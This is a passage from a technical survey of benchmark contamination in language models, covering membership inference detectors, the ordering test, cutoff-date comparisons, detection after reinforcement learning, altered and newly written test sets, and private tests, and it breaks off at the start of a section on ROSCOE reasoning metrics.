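This evidence has a serious flaw, because old and new articles differ in more than whether the model trained on them. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, trained a classifier that only counts words, without querying a language model. It caught 94.7% of WikiMIA's members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members. At the same false-alarm rate, the best published detector had caught 43.2%. Checking only whether a text mentioned a date from 2023 or later caught 52.3%.

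For a fairer test, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the training data, its order and copies of the models saved during training. Because the order was random, texts from before and after a saved copy differ only in whether that copy had trained on them. Across six detectors and five models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, no AUROC was significantly above 0.5, and Min-K% scored between 0.49 and 0.50. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) had reached a similar conclusion in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* They attributed the detectors' poor performance to very large datasets that models see only a few times, and to the unclear boundary between members and unseen texts that resemble them. New detectors, including *Gap-K%* (2026), still rely on WikiMIA, although *Gap-K%*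 also uses a second dataset.

Leaked test problems can be easier to detect than ordinary web pages. Shi and colleagues mixed 200 items from each of four benchmarks into 27 million tokens of web text and continued training a 7-billion-parameter model on the mixture. Min-K% separated these items from unused items of the same benchmarks with an average AUROC of 0.86, a result that differences in date cannot explain. The plain average did almost as well (0.84). However, the conditions favoured detection. When the researchers cut the learning rate (the size of each training update) by a factor of ten, the AUROC on one benchmark fell from 0.91 to 0.64. After a real leak, a model may also train on trillions more tokens.

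Researchers can learn more from a model's probabilities by training many reference models for comparison. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) did this for models of up to a billion parameters in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The attack worked, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings, and no outsider could afford to run it on a leading model. Combining weak evidence from many documents is more practical. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership tests work on language models when evidence is combined this way. The approach suits benchmarks because they have hundreds of items.

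### The ordering test

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, pool the evidence by using the order of a benchmark's items. The order in the public file is usually arbitrary. If a model gives that order a clearly higher probability than other orders of the same items, it has probably trained on the file. The test goes as follows:

1. Join all the items in their published order and compute the log-probability of the whole text.
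2. Shuffle the items at random *m* times and compute the log-probability of each shuffled version.
3. Count the shuffles that score higher than the published order, and calculate *p* = (number of higher-scoring shuffles + 1) / (*m* + 1).

Suppose an auditor shuffles the file 99 times and two of the shuffled orders score higher than the published order. The published order then ranks third among 100, so *p* = (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03. If the model was not trained on the file, the published order is equally likely to have any rank, so it would be in the top three only 3% of the time. An auditor who reports contamination only when *p* ≤ 0.01 would therefore wrongly flag at most 1% of models that were not trained on the file.

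The argument requires the items to be exchangeable, meaning that every order was equally likely before publication. Some files violate this assumption. The questions on an AIME exam generally get harder from 1 to 15, and a model might prefer that order without having seen the exam. A file may also number its items or put near-duplicates next to each other.

With 99 shuffles, *p* can never be below 0.01, and a limit of 0.001 would take 999. Oren and colleagues avoid this cost by cutting the file into *r* blocks of neighbouring items and shuffling within each block. For block *i*, they compute

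*s*ᵢ = log *p*(published order) − average log *p*(shuffled orders).

If the model has not seen the file, these differences average zero, which a one-sided *t*-test can check. With 50 blocks, an average difference of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 2, *t* is 0.6/(2/√50), or 2.1, and *p* is about 0.02.

To measure the test's sensitivity, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets, each repeated a known number of times. The test did not detect any of the three sets that appeared once, with *p*-values from 0.16 to 0.48. For sets that appeared ten or more times, *p* was below one in ten billion. In further trials, the threshold for detection was around four copies.

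They then audited four open models of the time on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. For GSM8K, *p* was between 0.51 and 0.77. The lowest value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions, which is borderline given how many tests they ran. As a control, they included a model trained only on biomedical papers. This was useful for MMLU, which consists of 57 separate files. The test flagged 14 of them for the biomedical model or for GPT-2, which predates MMLU, so the questions in those files were probably not in an arbitrary order.

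*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the ordering test to multilingual benchmarks with a significance threshold of 0.001 and reported contamination in all but one of the open models it tested. A file with a non-random order can produce positive results for many models at once even without contamination, so the strength of such a finding depends on the evidence that the items are exchangeable.

The ordering test detects only copies that keep the benchmark's items in their original order. It cannot detect paraphrases, copies of single problems on different websites, or shuffled fine-tuning data. The auditor also needs to know the probability the model assigns to a supplied text, which many commercial services do not provide.

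### Scores before and after the training cutoff

Comparing scores by date requires only the model's answers. An auditor splits the problems into those published before the model's training data ends and those published after, and calculates

*D* = accuracy after − accuracy before.

A clearly negative *D* suggests that the model had seen some of the older problems. With 200 problems in each group and accuracies of 60% before the cutoff and 50% after it, *D* is −10 points and its standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/200 + 0.5 × 0.5/200), or 4.9 points, so the drop is only just significant at the 5% level. Interpreting the drop as contamination also depends on the two groups being equally hard and the stated cutoff being correct.

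LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of dated programming problems, is the best-known case in which older models did worse on problems published after their training cutoffs. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) examined how much such drops depend on the form of the questions. They had a language model write 1,643 questions based on theorems from mathematics and physics papers posted over 26 months, then tested eight models from four developers. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.19 points after the models' cutoffs, whereas it should have fallen if exposure to the papers had helped.

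The researchers also made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of 400 of these papers, and three models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on papers from after their cutoffs. With about 2,000 blanks in total, differences this small could be due to chance. On a similar set based on another collection of papers, three other models had larger drops of 3.5 to 5.3 points.

Zhang, Dev and colleagues had a model rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same solutions still worked. On the rewritten problems, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear drop after their training cutoffs. The researchers think rewriting stops a model from recognizing problems it has seen. But on questions about news events, rewriting only reduced GPT-4o-mini's drop from 7.6 to 5.0 points.

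A model may be contaminated even if its performance does not drop. One test used 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2 and estimated which training documents had most influenced the model's answers. The source paper ranked first as an influence for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions, but for only 17.5% of the questions written by a language model. The model had trained on the papers in both cases, but the second kind of question largely hid the connection.

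A drop in accuracy on newer problems isn't proof of contamination either, because those problems may be harder, as AIME 2025 was for the small models that Hochlehnert and colleagues tested. On factual questions, a drop may only mean that the model doesn't know about recent events. Newer questions may also be easier, which could hide a real effect of contamination. Zhang, Dev and colleagues suggest this could happen if recent papers contain more trivial results.

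### Fine-tuning on leaked problems in reasoning models

Most of these detectors are older than today's reasoning models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated such models to test whether the detectors still work, in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*. They took six benchmarks, including AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, and added a random half of each one's questions to the training data, with solutions by a stronger model. A good detector should distinguish these questions from the other half.

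Auditors don't have the traces that a developer trained on. The researchers therefore had the model write eight responses to each question, ran each of ten detectors on the responses and averaged the results.

Clean fine-tuning brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to an average accuracy of 38.4%. Adding the leaked questions raised it by 8.8 points, to 47.2%. The researchers then trained the contaminated model further by reinforcement learning on clean problems. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned four finished reasoning models on leaked questions as the last step, which raised their average scores by 2.7 to 11.8 points. The table gives the AUROC of four of the detectors, averaged over the benchmarks. The last column shows the range across the four finished models.

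| Detector | What it measures | Contaminated fine-tuning | After clean reinforcement learning | Contamination as the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | Probability relative to a reference model | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.52–0.66 |
| Min-K% | Probability of the least likely tokens | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.55–0.62 |
| Max-K% | Probability of the most likely tokens | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.51–0.59 |
| CDD | Similarity between repeated responses | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.50–0.56 |

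All ten detectors got worse on average after reinforcement learning. Of the five that started close to guessing, three barely changed and two fell by 0.05 to 0.06. LiRA remained fairly accurate, but it requires access to data like the developer's own, which an outsider usually lacks. The best detector that needs no reference model fell from about 0.75 to 0.61. Longer reinforcement learning weakened the detectors further. Results for single benchmarks are noisy, since each half of an AIME test has only 15 questions. On AIME 2024, LiRA improved from 0.82 to 0.88.

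Part of the inflated score remained after reinforcement learning. With the same training, the contaminated Qwen model scored 45.6% and the clean one 40.5%, so the advantage shrank from 8.8 to 5.0 points. Wang, Li and colleagues put the remaining advantage at 7.1 points, but they compare the contaminated model after reinforcement learning with a clean model that had none. For a Llama model, the advantage fell from 7.4 to 6.3 points.

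During reinforcement learning, the evidence of contamination can fade faster than the advantage it gives the model's score. The detectors rely on a gap in confidence between seen and unseen questions. Reinforcement learning makes a model more confident in its successful responses to both kinds, but its confidence on unseen questions has more room to rise, so the gap narrows. The score depends on whether the model reaches the right answer, which it can still do using what it learned from the leaked solutions.

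When contamination came last, there was little gap between the two halves from the start. The finished models already reasoned well, and training on the leaked half raised their confidence on the other half by a similar amount. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that the models learned knowledge and ways of reasoning that also apply to similar problems. Detectors that look for memorized text miss this kind of learning, which resembles the gains on unseen items in the experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues.

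### Leaks in reinforcement learning

Test questions can also leak into the reinforcement learning stage itself. This stage does not teach the model to reproduce a given text, so a leaked question need not become more probable. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, look for a different trace. They assume that a model rewarded repeatedly on one question settles into one way of solving it and has trouble finding another. Their detector, Self-Critique, works in three steps:

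1. Have the model solve the problem, always taking the most likely token. At each position *t*, record the entropy *H*ₜ = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*), summed over all possible next tokens *v*. It is close to zero when the model is nearly certain of the next token.
2. Show the model its solution, tell it to solve the problem differently, and record the entropies again.
3. Compare the two lists of entropies, *E*₁ and *E*₂. The score is cos(*E*₁, *E*₂) × (length of the shorter list / length of the longer list), with zeros added to the shorter list for the cosine. A high score suggests that the model could not leave its first path.

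Tao and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on data that included half of AIME 2024, half of AIME 2025 and part of two sets of generated logic puzzles. The detection method Self-Critique had an average AUROC of 0.70 on one model and 0.64 on the other. Five older detectors, including Min-K%, scored between 0.42 and 0.59. Self-Critique also works when a service returns only the three most likely tokens at each position.

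Self-Critique is better than guessing, but its AUROC of 0.70 is too low to establish whether a particular question leaked. The AIME results again depend on 15 questions in each half. This type of leak may also affect the score less. In the experiments by Wang, Li and colleagues, including the test questions in a short run of reinforcement learning did not significantly change accuracy compared with using only clean questions.

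### What a positive or negative result proves

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that membership tests are not sound evidence. To accuse a developer of training on a text *x*, an auditor should know how often the test would accuse an innocent one. This false positive rate is

FPR = Pr(the test flags *x* | the model trained without *x*),

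where the probability is over repeated training runs. Measuring it would mean training the same model many times without *x*, which an outsider cannot do. Auditors often try the test on texts that the model cannot have seen, but those texts may differ from *x* in date, style or subject.

Even a perfectly matched comparison could wrongly suggest that a model trained on a text. Suppose J. K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name by flipping a coin between Harry Potter and Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on her books would still assign the real text a higher probability than the version with the other name, because the web is full of pages about Harry Potter. This problem matters less for benchmarks than for copyright cases, because web pages that reveal a test's answers are also contamination.

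The false positive rate is known if someone made a random choice before publication. For example, a benchmark's creators could pick one meaningless string at random from 10,000 candidates and publish it with the test. A model that was never exposed to the string would have at most a 10 in 10,000 chance, or 0.1%, of ranking it among the ten most likely candidates. The ordering test is sound for the same reason if the creators shuffled their items at random, as Oren and colleagues recommend. Zhang, Das and colleagues also accept verbatim reproduction of a long, distinctive passage as evidence of exposure, since a model is very unlikely to produce one by chance.

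Other positive results need to be compared with results on unseen material. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) removed a word from each of 513 MMLU questions or hid one of the wrong options, and had six models fill the gap. On average, they flagged 72.5% of the questions as memorized. They compared the models' success at restoring the missing word with a random draw from the vocabulary, which would be right about 0.002% of the time. But a capable model can often infer a missing word from the sentence, so the useful baseline is its success on questions it cannot have seen. Wu and colleagues had such a baseline for Qwen2.5, which could complete many old problems but almost none of the newest.

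Even proof that a model has seen a test set does not show that its score is too high. The ordering test can detect a test set that appears about four times in the training data, yet models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained on up to ten copies of MATH scored no better than models that had not seen it. The two experiments used different models and tests, however, so their results are not directly comparable.

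A weak detector provides little evidence about any single question, whether it flags the question or not. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 questions leaked, and a detector flags 20% of the leaked questions and 10% of the clean ones, which is typical of an AUROC of about 0.62. It will flag 20 leaked questions and 90 clean ones, so only 18% of the flagged questions leaked. Of the 890 questions it doesn't flag, 80 leaked, or 9%, compared with 10% of all the questions.

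A negative result can rule out only the kinds of exposure that the method has been shown to detect. Oren and colleagues could infer from their trials with planted copies that the models they audited had probably not seen most of the test files more than two to ten times. A negative result from the usual detectors doesn't support a similar limit on a reasoning model's exposure, because those detectors missed leaks that had raised scores by several points.

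## New, altered and private tests as a remedy

An evaluator who can't prove that a model saw an old test can give it a new one. If the model does clearly worse on new problems of the same kind, its old score may have been too high. The expected drop from the old test to the new one is

*c*(*b* − *a*) + *d*,

where *c*(*b* − *a*) is, as before, the number of points that leaked items added to the old score, and *d* is the accuracy the model would lose even without a leak because the new problems are harder. Chance then moves the measured drop up or down. A drop can therefore have three causes, and each needs its own check.

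| Cause | Example with Beth's cookies | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | The model still answers 6 after the number of batches changes | Test models from before the old test came out |
| Greater difficulty | The new version has 37 batches and 111 people | Have people take both versions |
| Noise | The model slips on one version and solves most others | Test many versions and calculate the uncertainty |

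### GSM1k, a newly written twin

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built GSM1k, a test modelled on GSM8K, for the data company Scale AI. Annotators looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones with a given number of steps, without using language models. Other annotators solved the new problems without seeing the intended answers, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this check and a final audit. The team kept 1,250, chosen so that their answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

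The researchers checked in several ways whether GSM8K and GSM1k were equally hard. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two models trained only on data from before GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both tests, but this is weak evidence because models of that generation could solve very few of these problems.

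The first version of the paper reported drops of up to 13%, which a later version revised to 8%. For a model that solves about 75% of both tests, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points, so a drop of 8 points is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a drop of 2 or 3 points could be. Most Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k, at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop.

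Leaked problems explain only part of this. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. But one of the most overfit models gave the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a reward model that scored reasoning steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this training passed on information about GSM8K solutions. The Llemma models showed almost no drop, although their training data contained a few GSM8K problems.

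The strongest models may have avoided a drop because their developers filtered the data better, or because the models could solve the new problems even without better filtering. The researchers favour the second explanation, since Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even the overfit models could solve new problems. In the first version of the paper, Phi-3 lost almost 10 points but still solved over 68% of GSM1k.

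A newly written twin of a benchmark shows how much a model gained from exposure to particular items. It can miss gains from practice on the same type of problem, because the twin contains such problems too. For example, a twin of MuSR would probably have missed the gains that Spiesberger and colleagues produced, which were just as large on unseen mysteries.

### GSM-Symbolic and altered numbers

Altering old problems takes less work than writing new ones. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with variables for the names and numbers. A template for Beth's cookies might have *x* batches of *y* dozen cookies shared equally among *z* people, where *z* must divide 12*xy* so that the answer is a whole number. The researchers filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-problem test, and ran 25 models on them.

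For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was in the upper part of the range of scores on the altered ones. Changing only the names had little effect on average accuracy, but changing the numbers lowered it. Scores also varied between versions, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. The researchers hypothesized that the models could not perform genuine logical reasoning and were imitating reasoning steps from their training data.

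The variation between versions is weak evidence for this. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, its score on 100 problems has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will differ by about 18 points on average. The observed gaps were smaller. A person who makes careless mistakes would show the same kind of variation.

The drop from the original problems is harder to dismiss. If each model were independently as likely to do better on the originals as worse, at least 21 of 25 would do better only about once in 2,000 tries. But the results weren't independent, because all the models took the same 100 original problems. If those problems were slightly easier than the altered ones, every model would tend to score lower on the altered ones.

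Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, called for a more careful statistical analysis within weeks of the paper's release. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, later re-tested 20 of the open models. For each one they fitted

log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = β₀ + β₁*v* + *u*,

where *P* is the probability of a correct answer, *v* is 1 for an altered problem and 0 for an original, and *u* is a separate adjustment for the difficulty of each template. Including *u* avoids counting 50 versions of one problem as 50 unrelated problems. The coefficient β₁ was significantly different from zero for only 8 of the 20 models. Chance alone would produce about one such result, so some of the models probably did have a real drop.

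The altered problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly. Długosz and colleagues measured the size of the numbers with γ, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as digits in a problem. Adding a digit to a number raises γ by about 1. When they added γ to the equation, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. For five of the eight, it was also not significant under any of four other prompts, two of which had the model write a program for the arithmetic.

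Długosz and colleagues found only two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, for which repeating learned patterns was the best remaining explanation. Still, a non-significant result doesn't prove that there was no drop, because an analysis with only 100 original problems could easily miss a drop of a few points. The analysis does show that the original experiment can't support a general claim about whether language models reason.

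Templates protect against recall of exact answers, but not against training on problems with the same structure. Once the templates are public, anyone can use them to generate thousands of training problems. Zhang and colleagues add that changing the numbers in old problems covers only a small part of the range of possible grade-school problems.

### Irrelevant clauses

The most widely cited result in GSM-Symbolic comes from problems with an extra clause that should not affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such clauses lowered the accuracy of every model, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem without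 the extra clause mostly did not help.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a re-test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original test problems were not public, so Opus 4.6 added new clauses, meant to be irrelevant, to 945 GSM-Symbolic problems. Accuracy fell by almost the same amount as in the original experiment, where GPT-4o dropped from 94.9% to 63.0%. GPT-5.5 then judged that only 117 of the clauses were truly irrelevant. On those problems, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, which is not significantly different from zero.

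The post concludes that the models had reasonably assumed that the extra information mattered. This is convincing for some of the rejected clauses, such as one stating that a review had reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point baskets as two-pointers, which would change his total. It is less convincing for the kiwis, since small kiwis still count toward the total. The filter may also have removed the clauses that confuse language models, because a language model did the filtering. When a second model did the filtering, it kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drops were still not significant.

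With only 117 problems and an accuracy around 95%, the standard error is about 2 points. The re-test therefore rules out a collapse in accuracy on problems with clearly irrelevant clauses, but not a small weakness. It also does not show how the stronger models released since then perform.

### Stress tests after reinforcement learning

Altered problems can also show what a model gained from a particular kind of training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on either the training section or the test section of a benchmark. They then tested both versions on the test section and calculated

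OPG = (accuracy after training on the test section − accuracy after training on the training section) / accuracy after training on the test section.

The "oracle performance gap" (OPG) compares a model's score after training on a benchmark's training section with its score after training on the test section. On MATH, the 7B model scored 74.8% after training on the training section and 74.4% after training on the test section, so the gap was slightly negative. On GSM8K, the scores were 91.1% and 91.8%. With supervised fine-tuning on MATH, the gap was large even when the training solutions included full reasoning traces, with 42.0% after training on the training section and 64.2% after training on the test section.

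Chen and colleagues conclude that keeping test problems out of training no longer makes a benchmark a good test of generalization. A simpler explanation for their result is that reinforcement learning doesn't show the model a solution to copy, so a short run may teach it little about particular problems, as in the short runs by Wang, Li and colleagues. Qwen2.5 is also a poor model for measuring the value of unseen problems because it had already been exposed to MATH.

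The researchers then ran three stress tests. In the first, they divided MATH into five levels of difficulty and trained a separate model on each. They report that training on harder problems led to better accuracy on the other levels, rising from 74.0% for the 7B model trained on level 1 to 84.1% for the one trained on level 5. But each average excludes the level the model was trained on, so the level 1 model isn't tested on the easiest problems and the level 5 model isn't tested on the hardest. The untrained model's accuracy on the same sets of problems also rises, from 72.5% to 83.4%. Compared with the untrained model, training on level 5 gained only 0.8 points on the other levels, less than training on any other level.

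For the second test, they trained a model on 2,000 similar problems and tested it on five sets of 80 that were increasingly unlike them. Its score rose by 17.5 percentage points on the most similar set and fell by 2.5 on the least similar. The researchers describe the loss as evidence that narrow training can be harmful, but it amounts to only two problems out of 80. The results support only the finding that the gain disappeared outside the narrow range of training problems.

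The third test changed a rule of mathematics and told the model to use the new one. For example, if addition comes before multiplication, then 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. The 7B model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and the 3B model's from 64.2% to 36.0%. In the example the researchers describe, the model used the familiar order of operations instead of the new rule. This shows that a well-learned rule can override an instruction, but it isn't evidence that the model memorized the test. The comparison includes only models already trained with reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether that training caused the failures.

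### Regularly refreshed tests

LiveBench and MathArena test models on recent problems. LiveBench regularly adds questions based on new sources, such as competitions and scientific papers, and MathArena runs models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place. If a model's training data ends before the problems come out, it can't contain exact copies of them. Later models, however, may have the same problems in their training data.

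New problems can still resemble old ones, and a model with web access may find the answers. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) adds that refreshing a test takes a lot of work and makes it harder to track progress. Suppose the best model scores 60% on last year's questions, and a newer model scores 60% on this year's. The newer model may be better if this year's questions are harder. Running the older model on the new questions would show which model is better, as long as neither was trained on them.

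Refreshing a test also doesn't keep it difficult. The AIME has new questions every year but is saturated all the same.

### Private tests and saturation

A private test keeps the problems and answers out of public training data for longer. It doesn't stop a model from learning the source material or the general type of problem, and outsiders can't check the questions for faults. Testing a commercial model usually requires sending the problems to its developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues believed that developers would not train on GSM1k problems received this way, but kept some extra problems unused in case they did. They promised to publish the test by the end of 2025, or earlier if three independently built open models reached 95%.

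Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined whether private tests stay useful for longer. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models score too close together to distinguish and are near the highest score that seems achievable. For 60 text benchmarks, they took the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best *s*₅ and calculated

*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*]

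and *n* is the number of questions. *S* is close to 1 when the scores are close together. They classed 29 of the 60 benchmarks as highly saturated, with *S* of at least 0.7.

That count depends heavily on using √*n* where the ordinary formula for the standard error has *n*. The researchers chose √*n* to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. On a test with 500 questions and scores of 95% and 92%, *S* is 0.85, but with *n* it would be 0.02. When the researchers tested *n* instead, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, although the ranking of benchmarks changed little. The index also doesn't measure how high the scores are, so a benchmark on which five models all scored 40% would count as saturated too.

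Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private tests and concluded that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if private tests saturated 25% of the time and public ones 50%, there would be a 26% chance that at least two of the four private tests were saturated.

A private test can saturate simply because models get better at the task, as the researchers point out, so this finding is weak evidence about contamination. It doesn't show that leaks are harmless or that high scores on private tests are inflated.

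Older and smaller tests were more often saturated. The researchers suggest that years of optimization against a fixed test make scores converge, but older tests were also written for weaker models. The formula partly accounts for the link with size, because a larger *n* lowers *S* for the same scores.

### Publishing a test without its text

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose a test that anyone could run but nobody could train on. A language model processes a question in layers. At each layer it computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which later tokens use to get information from earlier ones. To start writing an answer, the model needs only these vectors and one more for the last token of the question, whereas ordinary training needs the tokens themselves. The researchers would therefore publish the vectors and the correct answer but keep the text of the question secret.

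The vectors work only in the model that produced them. For other models, the proposal relies on a mathematical conversion based on the finding that different models represent text in similar ways. Any conversion errors would lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its ability, and might affect some models more than others.

A more serious problem is that the published vectors must contain enough information to answer the question. Someone with the original model could load them, add an instruction to repeat the question, and probably recover much of the text. The first layer is also easy to decode, because each token's key there depends only on the token and its position. An attacker could calculate the key for every token in the vocabulary and look for a match. The proposal requires that the text be impractical to recover, but simply publishing the vectors doesn't seem to meet that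 requirement.

### Problems without a published answer

The best evidence that leading models do more than recall answers comes from problems with no published answer. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The answers were numbers or sequences that a model could not easily guess. Five agents, each a language model with tools for writing and running programs, attempted every problem once with web search and once without.

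| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

An agent that solves 49 of 50 problems in a single run could have a true accuracy as low as about 89%. Small differences between the agents may be due to chance, but the overall result isn't. Finding answers online can't explain it either, since Astra solved 46 problems without web search.

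Some contributors used AI tools to work out their solutions, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out leaks. However, they initially marked several of Astra's correct answers wrong because the experts' solutions contained errors. A model that had memorized those solutions would have repeated the errors.

Memory still helped, because many problems required formulas from research papers that the agents could often reproduce without looking them up. But memory alone wasn't enough for one problem, which asked for a four-dimensional version of a published five-dimensional calculation about black holes. Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the wrong answer, while Astra adapted them correctly.

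Leaks are harder to rule out for GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Most of the problems are private, but OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of them.

Solving an open problem is stronger evidence, because there is no answer to leak. Chandra and colleagues list several that AI agents solved in 2026. One is the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. OpenAI's proof shows that a solution can break down in finite time. Another is the conjecture that a random network on a grid has no infinite connected cluster exactly at the threshold where such clusters start to appear. Both results have machine-checked proofs. For some of the other problems, the people who prompted the agents had no formal mathematical training.

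These successes show what the strongest systems can do, but not how often they succeed, because nobody publishes a full list of the open problems on which they failed. The successes also don't show that a smaller model with a high score on MATH has the same ability.

### The sceptical case

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that general machine intelligence is impossible. Training finds a model with a low average error on a sample of data. That error predicts future performance only if future situations come from the same distribution as the sample. They argue that human life keeps producing situations from outside that distribution, so a high score on a fixed test can't show that a model will handle them. When test items leak into the training data, the score is even less informative. They cite the problems with SWE-bench Verified and Chatbot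 Arena as examples of Goodhart's law.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument works well against treating a score on a fixed public test as evidence of general intelligence. They also accept that a flawed benchmark doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability. But they predict that machines will fail on new material because machines can't cope with text that wasn't in their training data. The physics calculations and the open problems contradict this prediction. A proof that no one had written before can't have been in the training data, even if many of its techniques were.

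A narrower sceptical argument is harder to answer, namely that success on the physics problems and the open mathematical problems may not carry over to work where the goal is unclear or the result is hard to check. Those problems were all clearly stated and had solutions that someone could check, like the problems used in reinforcement learning. Chandra and colleagues say that their problems mostly required known techniques, and that agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. In their experience, agents were also poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a simpler one when stuck.

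The evidence therefore shows that leading models can solve many new, clearly stated problems, some of them extremely hard, so they do more than repeat memorized answers. It doesn't show that they reason well in general. The score on any one public benchmark may still overstate their ability to solve new problems, especially for smaller models. TheoPhysEval graded only the final answers, so its scores don't show whether the derivations were sound.

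## ROSCOE and other metrics that compare the text of reasoning steps

Grading the steps of a solution takes much more work than grading its answer. For *ROSCOE* (2022), Golovneva, Chen and colleagues at Meta had five experts mark the errors in short solutions written by language models, which took about two and a half minutes per solution. Anonymous crowd workers were too inaccurate, even when paid an average of more than $30 an hour. *ROSCOE* introduces 18 automatic scores for detecting such errors.

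Seven of these scores require a reference, which is a correct solution to compare with the model's. The other 11 need only the problem and the model's solution, so they work on problems that nobody has solved by hand. *ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) calls ROSCOE the first step towards evaluating reasoning without references. ROSCOE's scores measure how similar, compatible or fluent pieces of text are, and none carries out a calculation.

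### Nine types of error

Golovneva and colleagues read solutions by GPT-3 and other models of the time and sorted the errors into nine types. The examples below again use the problem about Beth's cookies.

| Error type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | The language is faulty or unnatural | "Beth bake four batch." |
| Factuality | A detail doesn't match the problem | "Beth bakes five batches." |
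| Hallucination | The problem doesn't mention the information, which is irrelevant or wrong | "Two of the people dislike cookies." |
| Redundancy | The information may be true but isn't needed | "96 is also divisible by 3." |
| Repetition | The step restates an earlier one | "There are 96 cookies. Beth has 96 cookies in total." |
| Missing step | The solution lacks something needed for the correct answer | "There are 8 dozen, so each person eats 8 ÷ 16, or half a cookie." |
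| Coherency | Steps contradict each other or don't follow | "There are 96 cookies. The 16 people share the 72 cookies." |
| Commonsense | The model lacks general knowledge | "A dozen is 10." |
| Arithmetic | A calculation is wrong | "8 × 12 = 86." |

### Four families of scores

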